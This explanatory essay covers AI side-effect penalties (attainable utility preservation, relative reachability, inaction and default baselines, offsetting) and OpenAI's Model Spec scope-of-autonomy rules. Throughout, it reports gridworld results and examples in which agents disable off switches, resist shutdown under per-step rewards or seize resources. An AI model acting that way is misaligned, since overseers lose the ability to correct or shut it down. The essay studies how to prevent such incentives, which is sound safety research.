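Suppose a factory robot has to deliver a part to the loading bay. If it takes the shortcut, it earns a task reward of 1 but knocks over an open tin of paint. The detour takes longer and earns 0.8. The three auxiliary goals are keeping the floor clean, assembling widgets and spending time at the loading bay.

| Auxiliary goal | $Q$ for doing nothing | $Q$ for the shortcut | $Q$ for the detour |
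| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the floor clean | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| Assemble widgets | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Spend time at the loading bay | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 | 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 |

The scale is 40 + 30 + 30 = 100. If we treat the whole delivery as a single action, the shortcut is worth $1 - 0.6\lambda$, the detour $0.8 - 0.2\lambda$, and doing nothing 0.

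| $\lambda$ | Shortcut | Detour | Doing nothing | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | Detour |
| 5 | −2.00 | −0.20 | 0 | Nothing |

The robot takes the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the detour when $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 4, and neither when $\lambda$ is above 4. It spares the floor without a rule about paint because the spill happens to affect two of the three gauges. If all three goals had concerned the loading bay, the robot would have spilt the paint whenever $\lambda$ was low enough for it to make the delivery.

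An action that leaves the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal has an unscaled penalty equal to the scale, so it lowers the agent's reward by exactly $\lambda$. In Turner and colleagues' test worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing the task therefore gave a net reward of $1-\lambda$, and agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished.

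Turner and colleagues say that $\lambda$ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. They suggest starting with a cautious value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues, like Armstrong and Levinstein, worry that a designer who does this may skip over the useful values. In the factory, someone who tried 5 and then 0.4 would go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that spills the paint.

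*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with one that changes while the system runs. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques with guarantees about error rates, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This is an advantage when mistakes are frequent and minor, but a limit on the long-run rate is less reassuring when one mistake could be catastrophic.

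### Why AUP still needs rollouts

Because $Q_i$ includes future rewards, AUP can register some delayed effects without a rollout. If the agent can't catch a vase after letting go of it, letting go immediately reduces its ability to pursue goals that need the vase. But $Q_i$ is calculated as if the agent will pursue goal $i$ from the next step on, which can hide an effect that the agent could still prevent.

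Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an off switch. A robot will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot is on. With a discount factor of 0.99, disabling the switch at once gives a $Q$ of 100. Doing nothing gives 99, because a robot maximizing the auxiliary reward would disable the switch at the second step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1. With rollouts, the robot is on in one branch and off in the other, so the penalty is about 100.

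### Gains as well as losses

Relative reachability counts only losses of ability, while AUP uses absolute values and so counts gains too. Turner and colleagues admit that counting gains seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at what it is supposed to do. They count gains because people also need to be able to correct the agent.

In the earlier example of the robot with the off switch, if doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch raises the value of the auxiliary goal from 0 to 100. A rule that counts only losses gives no penalty for this, while AUP penalizes the full change of 100. AUP also doesn't encourage the robot to switch itself off unprompted, because if nobody is about to press the switch, the baseline value is 100 and shutting down would lose all of it.

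Turner argues that most goals are easier to achieve with more power and resources, so an agent that acquires them raises most of its auxiliary values at once. If the factory robot takes the only forklift, it can do more, but the workers can do less. Both measures cover only the agent's abilities, so a rule that counts only losses would not penalize the seizure. Counting gains as well would penalize it, which indirectly protects the workers.

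Either rule can go with either measure. Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as special cases of

$$d(s;s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state, each $x$ is a state to reach or a goal to pursue, $V_x$ is how well the agent can do so, and $w_x$ is a weight. Counting only losses means setting $f(d) = \max(d,0)$, and counting every change means setting $f(d) = |d|$. The off-switch argument therefore concerns $f$, and it would apply equally to relative reachability. *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that versions of both measures that counted only losses disabled an off switch in a small test world, while versions that counted every change did not.

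It also warns that penalising gains can hinder changes people want. In the factory, both routes bring the robot closer to the loading bay, and AUP adds a penalty of 10 for that even though it is the point of the task. If AUP penalised only losses, the total penalty would be 50 for the shortcut and 10 for the detour. The robot would be just as careful with the paint, still switching from the shortcut to the detour at $\lambda = 0.5$, but it would keep delivering parts until $\lambda$ reached 8 instead of 4.

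Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system running a chemical plant that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. People would want the system to use this method, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* avoids this problem by penalising only negative effects. Designers who use such a penalty would need another way to stop an agent from hiding when people come to switch it off.

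Counting gains doesn't help when people lose something that the agent had no prospect of using. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full value. So if the agent sets off events that smash a vase on the other side of the world, its auxiliary values hardly change, even if the vase meant a lot to its owner.

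## Comparing with a chosen default instead of inaction

Every inaction baseline rests on the assumption that doing nothing is neutral. This works for a cleaning robot, which can stand still without hurting anyone, but much less well for a driver, who will soon hit something if they do nothing at 70 miles an hour.

### Other people's driving

Rohin Shah argued against the stepwise inaction baseline with an example in which you are driving to work. If the other drivers all fell into a coma, there would be many accidents, and you would be stuck in a huge traffic jam. Measured against that outcome, the other drivers are constantly having an enormous impact on you just by continuing to drive.

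Hardly anyone thinks of traffic that way, so Shah suggested comparing an agent's conduct with what people expected it to do. You expected the other drivers to drive normally, so when they do, they have roughly zero impact on you. A driver who fell into a coma and caused a crash would have a large impact.

Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline has problems, but thought inaction could still be the right comparison if it started earlier. The other driver would then never have left the garage, instead of falling asleep at the wheel. Shah doubted that anyone could say when a person's inaction should start. A training run in reinforcement learning has a definite first step, but a driver's inaction could begin in the garage, in bed that morning or years before. He added that the roads in this baseline are always empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120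 miles an hour.

Suppose your journey takes 30 minutes in normal traffic, 15 minutes on empty roads and two hours if everyone else passes out.

| What the other drivers do in the baseline | Your journey in the baseline | Impact of their driving normally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass out at the wheel | 120 minutes | Saves you 90 minutes |
| Never leave home | 15 minutes | Costs you 15 minutes |
| Drive as you expected | 30 minutes | None |

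Shah's objection about empty roads works only if all the drivers stay home at once. If just one stayed home, the road would be almost as full and you might arrive a second earlier, which is close to how much one ordinary car matters to most people. The coma example works even for a single driver, because one unconscious person in the next lane can cause a crash.

Krakovna also pointed out that Shah's own baseline is a counterfactual, since you have to work out what would have happened if the agent had behaved as expected. Suppose you expect a 30-minute journey, but a burst water main adds 20 minutes and a driver who blocks a junction adds another 5. You arrive 25 minutes later than expected, but to find the driver's impact, you have to imagine him driving as you expected while the water main still bursts. That journey would take 50 minutes and the real one took 55, so his impact is 5 minutes.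 Your expectations determine only what the driver does in the baseline, and everything else happens as it really did.

She also objected on practical grounds that the baseline requires a lot of information from people, which is subjective and hard to obtain, and that someone who is undecided may have no definite expectation to report. Shah accepted much of this and suggested that there may be no natural baseline. He had proposed his baseline to predict what people would call impactful. He had no strong opinion about what to penalise an AI system for, though he thought the driving example counted against using stepwise inaction for that purpose too.

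Expected conduct is also ambiguous, because "expect" can mean "predict" or "require". A teacher expects her whole class to hand in their homework, even if she predicts that five of them won't. If expected conduct means predicted conduct, a driver known for running red lights has no impact when he runs another. If it means required conduct, he has an impact every time he runs one, but somebody has to decide what is required. The traffic example doesn't show this ambiguity because most drivers do roughly what they should.

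### When doing nothing is unsafe

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the AI system harms neither its environment nor itself. Doing nothing is often unsafe in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving on a highway. They consider the stepwise baseline particularly risky because the comparison is with the agent giving up control in the middle of the task, when the car is already moving.

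The effect on a penalty can be perverse. Suppose a self-driving car uses attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, which is worth 100 when the car is in good order. The car is approaching a bend. If it does nothing, it hits a barrier and the goal's value falls to 5. If it cuts the corner and scrapes a row of parked cars, the value falls to 60. The table gives the penalties before scaling.

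| What the car does | Value afterwards | Compared with doing nothing, counting every change | Compared with doing nothing, counting only losses | Compared with staying in lane, by either rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Scrapes the parked cars | 60 | 55 | 0 | 40 |
| Stays in lane | 100 | 95 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty counts every change, good driving is penalized most. Scaling makes this worse because it divides the change by the value of doing nothing. The scaled penalty is 95 / 5 = 19, so with $\lambda = 1$ the car needs a task reward of more than 19 to make steering worthwhile. If the penalty counts only losses, the car can scrape the parked cars without a penalty, since that still leaves it better off than a crash would. Changing $\lambda$ can't put either column in the right order.

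The last column does have the right order. Its baseline is

$$b_t = T_{\pi_0}(s_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_0$ is a default policy that the designer has chosen and $T_{\pi_0}$ moves the world forward by one step in which the agent follows it. The stepwise inaction baseline is the special case in which $\pi_0$ always does nothing. What other drivers do during the step still cancels out, so the car has no reason to interfere with them.

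### When every action changes a great deal

Inaction baselines can also discourage agents from acting. For example, an agent that can predict how its movements will change the weather gets a large penalty for almost anything it does. Lindner and colleagues say this matters most when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, that an agent needs for many tasks. If the environment is sensitive only to atypical actions, such as firing a weapon, a large penalty is less of a problem because the agent can do most of its work without those actions.

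They advise against solving this by making the agent worse at prediction, because it needs to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects. Giving it a coarser description of the world may not work for long either, since an advanced system might benefit from changing how it represents the world, and its designers would then lose control over the level of detail.

Choosing a different default policy doesn't remove the problem. Two equally safe routes through a town disturb the air differently, so the car would get a large penalty for leaving its default route even if no one could object to the other route. The penalty now favours the default route over inaction, which is an improvement if the default gets the passenger to work.

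Lindner and colleagues suggest a remedy based on Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities. The designer compares $p(s_t \mid A)$, the probability of each state given the agent's actions, with $p(s_t \mid B)$, its probability given the baseline actions, rather than comparing two exact courses of events. Both probabilities average over disturbances that the agent didn't cause. Suppose the chance of rain on a certain day next month is 30 per cent whichever route the car takes. It may rain in one simulated future and not in another, but the difference in probability is zero. When they proposed this idea in 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had turned it into a working penalty.

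### Possible defaults

The most direct option is a policy that experts already know to be safe. For the car, that might mean slowing down gradually and stopping on the hard shoulder. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They argue that researchers still need to find safe baselines for continuous control before they can use impact penalties for such tasks.

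In the comments on Vika's post about baselines, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and comparing the agent with it at every step. The simpler policy would represent what should normally happen, and attainable utility preservation would then improve on it. A car trained this way would mostly follow the simpler policy and depart from it where the task reward justified the penalty.

But the simple policy's behaviour depends on how designers train it. If they use a reward that leaves out the vase, the policy may learn to walk into the vase and break it, and the main agent could then break vases without a penalty. If they train the policy to imitate people, it will pick up people's habits. For example, if it learns from drivers who speed past a school, speeding becomes the default, and the penalty falls on a car that slows down.

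To keep bad habits out of the default, designers could set it to the least harmful action available at each moment. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it can carry on into a crowd (100 units of harm), hit a wall (10) or run up a grassy slope (2). Hitting the wall prevents 90 units of harm compared with carrying on, but causes 8 more than taking the slope. The comparison with the slope is closer to how most people would judge a driver who had noticed it. Some philosophical theories of harm also use a default based on how someone ought to have behaved.

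This default requires a figure for the harm each option would do, and a designer with those figures would hardly need a baseline. Subtracting the slope's 2 from all three options still leaves the slope the best and the crowd the worst, so the designer could penalise the harm itself.

### What happens by default and what should happen

Turner suggested the simpler policy in response to a reader's question about a pedestrian. The reader had first asked whether an impact measure should take into account whether its baseline is good or bad. The default outcome is sometimes what should happen, but it can also be a death that the agent could prevent by braking. The reader thought that an agent should act differently when the default is bad and be penalized for changing it when the default is good.

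Krakovna, who posts as Vika, replied that impact measures don't judge what should happen. Specifying that usually requires people to supply information about each environment, which these measures are generally designed to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

The reader answered that killing someone through inaction feels different from inaction that kills nobody. Krakovna thought this feeling came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would remain without that word.

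Her comparison of an idle agent with one that was never deployed doesn't fit the self-driving car very well, because the car in the reader's example is already heading for the pedestrian, and a car that was never deployed wouldn't be on the road. Most people would hold the car's makers responsible even if we avoided the word "killing" and said that the pedestrian died while the car did nothing.

Krakovna's argument is stronger if "what should happen" refers to the whole world. Suppose a vase is sliding off a shelf, and the baseline contains an intact vase because vases should stay intact. An agent across the room then gets a penalty when the vase breaks, although it did not cause the fall. The agent also has a reason to prevent every other unwelcome change, including changes that people chose to make.

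A designer can avoid this by specifying only how the agent should behave. If the baseline is that the car stays in its lane and everything else takes its course, a vase that falls off a shelf in a nearby house would also fall in the baseline, so it doesn't count as the car's impact. Driving into a pedestrian does count, because the car wouldn't have done so if it had stayed in its lane. This approach still requires the human input that Krakovna hoped to avoid, but less of it than a full list of side effects would. Engineers need to describe one acceptable way to take a bend, but they don't need to rank all the others.

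### OpenAI's rules for AI agents

A designer can also let the person who sets the task choose much of the default, and compare the agent's conduct with what that person has authorised. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, has rules of this kind for AI assistants that can take actions such as sending emails, deleting files and spending money. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added these rules in September 2025, along with other changes for more autonomous use. It revised the document again in October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and its summaries of the last two revisions mention no change to these rules.

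OpenAI requires the assistant to work within a scope of autonomy that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the assistant proposes flights on certain dates, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether that sounds right.

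Once the user agrees, spending $3,900 on the trip is within the scope, although it is a large change compared with doing nothing. Spending $4,200 would exceed the scope, even if the extra $200 bought a hotel the user would have preferred. OpenAI allows no exception for actions that seem to be in the user's interest, and tells the assistant to ask for a broader scope if that would substantially improve the result.

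The same rule offers an answer to the case of the chemical plant that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The system would ask the operators about the discovery rather than ignore it or use it unprompted. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues similarly suggested treating a high impact penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback.

Authorisation is also harder to manipulate than a forecast. A robot can change your forecast by announcing that it will steal your wallet, but you still haven't authorised the theft. The weakness of authorisation is that people who see too many requests may approve them without reading. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to do this.

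Within the agreed scope, OpenAI tells the assistant to minimise side effects, and its wording implies several different comparisons:

| What OpenAI asks for | Comparison it implies |
| --- | --- |
| Actions narrowly tailored to the objective, with little additional impact | The least disruptive way of doing the task |
| Few "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting negative outcomes that the user may not have intended to allow | What the user expected |
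| Actions that are easy to reverse, preferably by the assistant itself | The state before the action |
| Inaction when two of the highest-level principles conflict | Doing nothing |

These comparisons can conflict with what the user has authorised. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. Deleting the emails doesn't depart from what the user authorised, but OpenAI's recommended reply proposes archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any removed by mistake. It also offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. The user's agreement doesn't determine whether effects on other people are acceptable, so OpenAI also asks for minimal disruption to non-users.

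No formula combines these considerations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a rubric for grey areas, which the model should balance against completing the task quickly and effectively. An impact penalty makes that trade-off with a number, $\lambda$, but here the model has to use its judgement. OpenAI also calls the Model Spec a target and acknowledges that its models don't yet follow it fully, so the rules are evidence of what the company wants, but not of how reliably a model can make these comparisons.

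The rules also require the assistant to prepare for inaction. Before an irreversible step, OpenAI wants the assistant to reduce the problems that would follow if its plan failed or someone abruptly shut it down, for example by making a backup. This is similar to using an inaction rollout, since both involve considering what would happen if the agent stopped now. Every scope must also include a timer, after which the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. An assistant can stop halfway through sorting emails without doing much harm, but if a car on a highway had such a timer, its engineers would have to make sure that it pulled over before the time ran out.

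## Whether one baseline can avoid interference, offsetting and ignored delayed harm

A designer who picks a default policy has to write and check one for each kind of task. Researchers have therefore hoped that one of the simpler baselines would work for every task, but each has a known fault. The agent may interfere with changes it did not cause, undo its own work to return the world to the baseline, or ignore harm that its actions cause later.

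| Baseline | Does the agent interfere? | Does it undo its own work? | Does it ignore delayed harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Yes | Only if its work changed the starting state | No |
| Initial inaction | No | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction without rollouts | No | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | No | Partly: it gets a penalty in advance, but then has no reason to prevent the harm |

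In a July 2020 post on baselines, published under the name Vika, Krakovna lists interference as the starting-state baseline's only fault. This is true for the vase on the conveyor belt, which was whole when the agent arrived, but not for the robot that built a bridge. The river had no bridge at the start, so the robot can reduce its penalty by demolishing the one it built.

Each baseline fails when the assumption that Turner and colleagues associate with it is false. The starting-state baseline fails in a sushi restaurant because things are not yet where people want them. The customer wants the dish to move along the belt and then disappear. The initial inaction baseline fails with the vase because nobody wants the belt to carry it to its destruction, which is why the designer built an agent to intervene.

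The stepwise baseline assumes that people have adjusted to what the agent has already done. But if a robot opened the front door a second ago, nobody has had time to respond, and the open door is already part of the baseline. A home contains furniture that should stay put, a heating timer that should keep running and people who adapt, so there is little reason to expect any one baseline's assumption to hold for all of it.

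### Gridworld comparisons from 2018 to 2020

Krakovna and colleagues (2018, revised 2019) and Turner and colleagues (2020) each compared the baselines in gridworlds, which are test worlds where an agent moves between squares. These early results come from worlds small enough for a program to store a separate value for every state.

Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with several deviation measures and trained an agent with every combination for 10,000 runs, repeating this 20 times. Three of their worlds were the sushi restaurant, the vase on the conveyor belt, and the box that the agent can push into a corner. They scored the agents with a function, hidden from the agents, that represented what the designer really wanted. They also used this score to choose the size of the penalty from eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each combination in each world. A real designer has no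 such score, so the experiments show each penalty at its best.

In the restaurant, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt. Agents with either inaction baseline left it alone. An agent with the starting-state baseline and a cruder penalty, based only on how hard it is to get back to the starting state, also left the sushi alone, but only because it can't get back to that state whatever it does. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choices.

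In the vase world, every penalty worked with the starting-state and stepwise baselines. With the initial inaction baseline, most penalties led the agent to rescue the vase, collect its reward and put the vase back. The clear exceptions were penalties that counted only losses and did not depend on how long it takes to reach a state. The agent can put a rescued vase back on the belt at any time, so these penalties did not count the rescue as a loss, and the agent had nothing to offset.

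Both of these worlds test whether a penalty creates a new fault, and agents with no penalty did well in them. The box world tests whether a penalty helps. The choice of baseline made no difference there. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility kept the box out of the corner with all three baselines, while agents with the cruder penalty failed with all three.

Turner and colleagues used five worlds and varied one feature of attainable utility preservation (AUP) at a time. Most of their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, and their 30 auxiliary goals were random.

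| World | What the agent should not do | Agents that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options | Push a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Damage | Bump into a person who is pacing to and fro | No penalty |
| Correction | Disable an off switch | No penalty; AUP with the starting-state baseline; AUP counting only losses; AUP without rollouts; relative reachability |
| Offset | Rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt | AUP with the initial inaction baseline; relative reachability |
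| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with the starting-state baseline |

The only agent to pass all five tests used AUP with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, and it penalized every change. Relative reachability did worse, but Turner and colleagues had tested it with the initial inaction baseline and penalized only losses. They expected it to pass too with the choices they had made for AUP, so the comparison is stronger evidence about those choices than about which measure is better.

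Whether an agent disables the off switch can depend on the details of the experiment, even with the same baseline. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it when they used the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues used the same environment and found that the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline. They thought this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible.

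The stepwise baseline looked like the best choice in these worlds, none of which required the agent to do something temporarily harmful and then undo it. An agent that never undoes anything could therefore get a perfect score.

### A door the robot should close

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, 2020) describes a robot that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. Doing nothing keeps the vase safe while the robot is indoors, but once the robot is outside with the door open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase. The stepwise baseline then includes the breakage.

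Rollouts detect the danger only when the robot opens the door. They predict that the vase will break if the robot does nothing afterwards, so the robot gets the penalty immediately, and the penalty is the same whether or not it later closes the door.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for reaching the shop, loses 1 for the time it takes to close the door, and gets a penalty of 5 for a broken vase. Suppose also that with the initial inaction baseline, the robot gets the penalty once, at the end of the trip.

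| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting only losses | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting every change | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 − 5 − 1 = −1 |
| Initial inaction | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

With the stepwise baseline, the robot scores better by leaving the door open. If the penalty counts every change, closing the door scores even worse, because saving the vase departs from what would otherwise happen. With the initial inaction baseline, the vase is intact because an idle robot would never have opened the door, so the robot gains 4 by closing it.

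An obvious fix is to refund the penalty when the robot prevents the harm. The robot would then get 10 − 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 for closing the door, which is the right incentive. But the same rule would bring back the problem with the conveyor belt. With the earlier penalty of 0.01 per step, the agent would get 1 − 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.97 for putting the rescued vase back and 0.84 for leaving it alone. These totals are the same as with the initial inaction baseline, which the stepwise penalty was meant to replace, and adding refunds gives the stepwise penalty the same strengths and weaknesses.

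### A car that should brake

In Krakovna's other example, a car earns a reward for reaching the end of a straight road. It has to accelerate to get moving, and then it keeps a constant speed unless it acts. There is a red light ahead, with a pedestrian crossing.

When the car accelerates, a rollout predicts that it will hit the pedestrian, so it incurs the penalty for the collision immediately. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means running the light. Under the stepwise baseline, the collision now carries no further penalty, but braking probably does, because it changes what would otherwise happen. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car never left its starting place and the pedestrian crossed safely, so hitting the pedestrian counts as a large deviation and the car has a reason to stop.

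A default policy of driving normally would also handle this case, but its designer would have to know about traffic lights.

Stuart Armstrong, replying to Vika Krakovna's post, thought the pedestrian example showed that an impact measure has to build in some understanding of what it measures, because a pedestrian's death is a disaster and a pigeon flying off the road is not. Krakovna answered that the deviation measure should make this distinction, while the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, large or small. The deviation measure can tell the two cases apart because a pedestrian's death closes off more options than startling a pigeon does.

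Another reader, Koen Holtman, doubted that counting lost options could reproduce people's views about whether to run over one person, several cats or a number of pigeons. Krakovna accepted that impact measures will probably need some knowledge of this kind. She thought agents might learn it by observing the world, without people spelling it out.

### The case for comparing from the start

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* concludes from the door example that designers should run the baseline from the start of the task. It proposes a bonus instead of a penalty. The agent earns extra reward if it can still do other tasks later, such as putting flowers in a vase that it might have broken.

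On its own, this bonus would make the agent interfere. Suppose a plate of food can be either uneaten or eaten, and somebody is about to eat it. While the food is uneaten, tasks that need uneaten food are possible, and so are tasks that need it eaten, after a short delay. Once it is eaten, only tasks of the latter kind remain. The paper works out that an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ gains by keeping the food uneaten whenever

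$$F(\text{uneaten}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten})$$

where $F$ is the probability that the next task will need the food in that condition. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent will take the food away from the person unless tasks that need it eaten are at least a hundred times as likely.

To prevent this, the paper limits the bonus to what an idle agent could have achieved. In a deterministic world, where chance plays no part, the bonus at step $t$ is proportional to

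$$\sum_i F(i)\,\min\big(V_i(s_t),\,V_i(s'_t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the initial inaction baseline, and $V_i$ is how well the agent could do task $i$ from that state. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, $V_i(s'_t)$ is zero for every task that requires the food to be uneaten, and the agent gains nothing by saving it. More generally, an agent that does nothing always receives the largest possible bonus. The paper uses this to prove that, in a deterministic world, the bonus never gives an agent a reason to interfere. It leaves stochastic worlds for later work.

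In the sushi restaurant, the agent with the unlimited bonus took the dish in every run, while the agent with the limited bonus never did. The agent with the limited bonus also avoided side effects in the other worlds where the researchers could compute the bonus exactly, but those worlds did not include the vase on the conveyor belt. According to the paper, its bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability in a deterministic world. Krakovna and colleagues' earlier agent put the vase back when it used relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline and discounting, so the new method should have the same fault unless the task reward prevents it.

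### When an agent should undo what it has done

Krakovna decides whether an agent should reverse an effect by asking whether the effect is part of the objective. A robot that opens a door to get to the shop should close it again, because opening the door is only a means. An agent whose task is to save a vase from a conveyor belt should not undo the rescue, because saving the vase is the objective. Lindner and colleagues make the same distinction between states that help an agent complete its task and the consequences of completing it.

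A robot that builds a bridge should take down its scaffolding and leave the bridge standing. The initial inaction baseline gives it a reason to remove both, while the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to remove either. Comparing two states of the world can't distinguish the scaffolding from the bridge, because the difference depends on what the designer wanted, and neither state contains that information.

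Changing the deviation measure can avoid some of these problems. Relative reachability that counts only losses and ignores distance was one of the exceptions in the vase world. Paired with the initial inaction baseline, it passed in all three of Krakovna and colleagues' side-effect worlds. It would also give the robot a reason to close the front door, because a broken vase can't be restored. But in the same experiments, the agent with this pairing disabled the off switch. The pairing also doesn't penalise anything reversible, so the bridge-builder could leave its scaffolding up for ever.

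### Rewarding the agent while the task stays done

Krakovna's main remedy is to choose the initial inaction baseline, accept that it encourages offsetting, and use the task reward to protect the results of the task. The designer gives this reward in every state in which the task is done, rather than only at the moment the agent finishes.

In the conveyor-belt example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each of the 20 steps on which the vase is whole and loses 0.1, the original penalty, for each step on which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 5 and the agent earns 4. If it rescues the vase and then puts it back, the vase breaks at step 8 and the agent earns 7 − 0.3 = 6.7. If it rescues the vase and does not put it back, it earns 20 − 1.6 = 18.4.

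Krakovna defends this by arguing that it is reasonable to ask designers to describe what an agent should achieve, even though they can't list everything it should leave alone.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other damage. In the example, saving the vase for good is now worth 14.4 more than doing nothing, so the agent would do it even if that caused a side effect with a penalty of 14. The original reward of 1 was too small to outweigh such a penalty. Careful tuning weakens this objection. A reward of 0.2 per step would still make leaving the vase alone the best choice, but would reduce the advantage over doing nothing to 1.6. However, the designer has to know roughly how large the penalty will be before choosing the reward.

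They also point out that many tasks have no finished state. A delivery robot, for example, receives a reward for each parcel it delivers, and there is no moment after which the deliveries "stay done".

Their remaining objection is that rewarding the agent at every step gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent rewarded once for the rescue has no more task reward to gain after that, but one rewarded at every step loses ten further rewards if someone switches it off at step 10. A penalty that counts gains in ability would discourage the agent from disabling the switch, as it did in Turner and colleagues' tests, but the penalty would now have to outweigh the rewards the agent would keep receiving.

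The remedy also protects only the results the designer thought to reward. If the robot earns a reward for as long as its bridge stands, it will keep the bridge. But the town that grew up on the far bank is, like the bridge, missing from the baseline, and the robot earns no reward for keeping it. Likewise, a reward for keeping cancer patients cured wouldn't stop an AI from offsetting the cures with other deaths.

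### Restarting the comparison at each reward

For cases where designers can't change the reward in this way, Krakovna suggests a hybrid of the two inaction baselines. The agent compares the world with one in which it has done nothing since its last reward. To catch delayed harm, it also runs inaction rollouts each time it receives a reward and at the end of the task.

This handles both standard examples. The agent on the conveyor belt receives its reward when it rescues the vase, so from then on the baseline contains a whole vase and the agent has no reason to put it back. The robot on its way to the shop gets no reward until it arrives, so the door is still shut in the baseline, and the robot closes it.

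The hybrid works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, but designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. If the robot earned one for getting out of the house, the comparison would restart with the door open and the robot would leave it open. If a car earned a reward for every metre, the comparison would restart every metre. Its baseline would then be almost the same as the stepwise baseline, and the car would run the red light.

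A reward can also come too early. Suppose a robot borrows a neighbour's ladder to fetch a cat from the roof, and earns its reward when the cat reaches the ground. The comparison then restarts before the ladder has been returned. The robot receives a penalty from the rollouts at that point for the neighbour's missing ladder, but it then has no reason to take the ladder back. It would have had a reason if it had been rewarded for as long as the cat stayed on the ground, under the ordinary initial inaction baseline.

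The initial inaction baseline also has a practical drawback, because the agent has to know how many steps have passed to work it out. The agent can work out the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, and standard learning methods rely on this property, known as the Markov property. Krakovna suggests picking one state at random from the predicted course of events without the agent and using it as the baseline throughout. Alternatively, the designer could impose a single penalty at the start by comparing a prediction of everything the agent will do with a prediction in which it does nothing. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an ordinary inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent is idle.

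Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still an unsolved problem and that it called for a new baseline. They suggested starting from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly causes. The agent would find its goal in the graph and leave alone whatever the goal causes, but it could undo anything else. The robot would leave the town alone because the town is an effect of the bridge, but it could take down the scaffolding, which is a cause of the bridge.

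This is the only proposal that represents the distinction people care about. Someone, or the agent itself, still has to draw the diagram correctly, and Lindner and colleagues did not know how to extend the proposal to tasks without a definite goal state. Some consequences of a goal are also unwelcome. If a robot builds a dam and the new lake floods a village, the flood is a consequence of the finished dam, so a robot following the rule would leave it alone.

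### Agents that gain by restricting themselves

Armstrong raised a different problem in his replies to Vika. He argued that the stepwise baseline makes an agent time-inconsistent, so it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. Somebody who controlled the restriction could take that reward and give the agent nothing but the restriction in return.

A robot in a corridor illustrates his argument. A blue button lies eight squares to the east, and pressing it earns a task reward of 1. Halfway along, a side passage leads three squares south to a red button. The only auxiliary goal is to press the red button, which is worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot's attainable utility for that goal is therefore $0.9^n$ from $n$ squares away. For simplicity, the example sets $\lambda$ to 1, omits the scaling and rollouts, and adds up rewards and penalties without discounting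 them.

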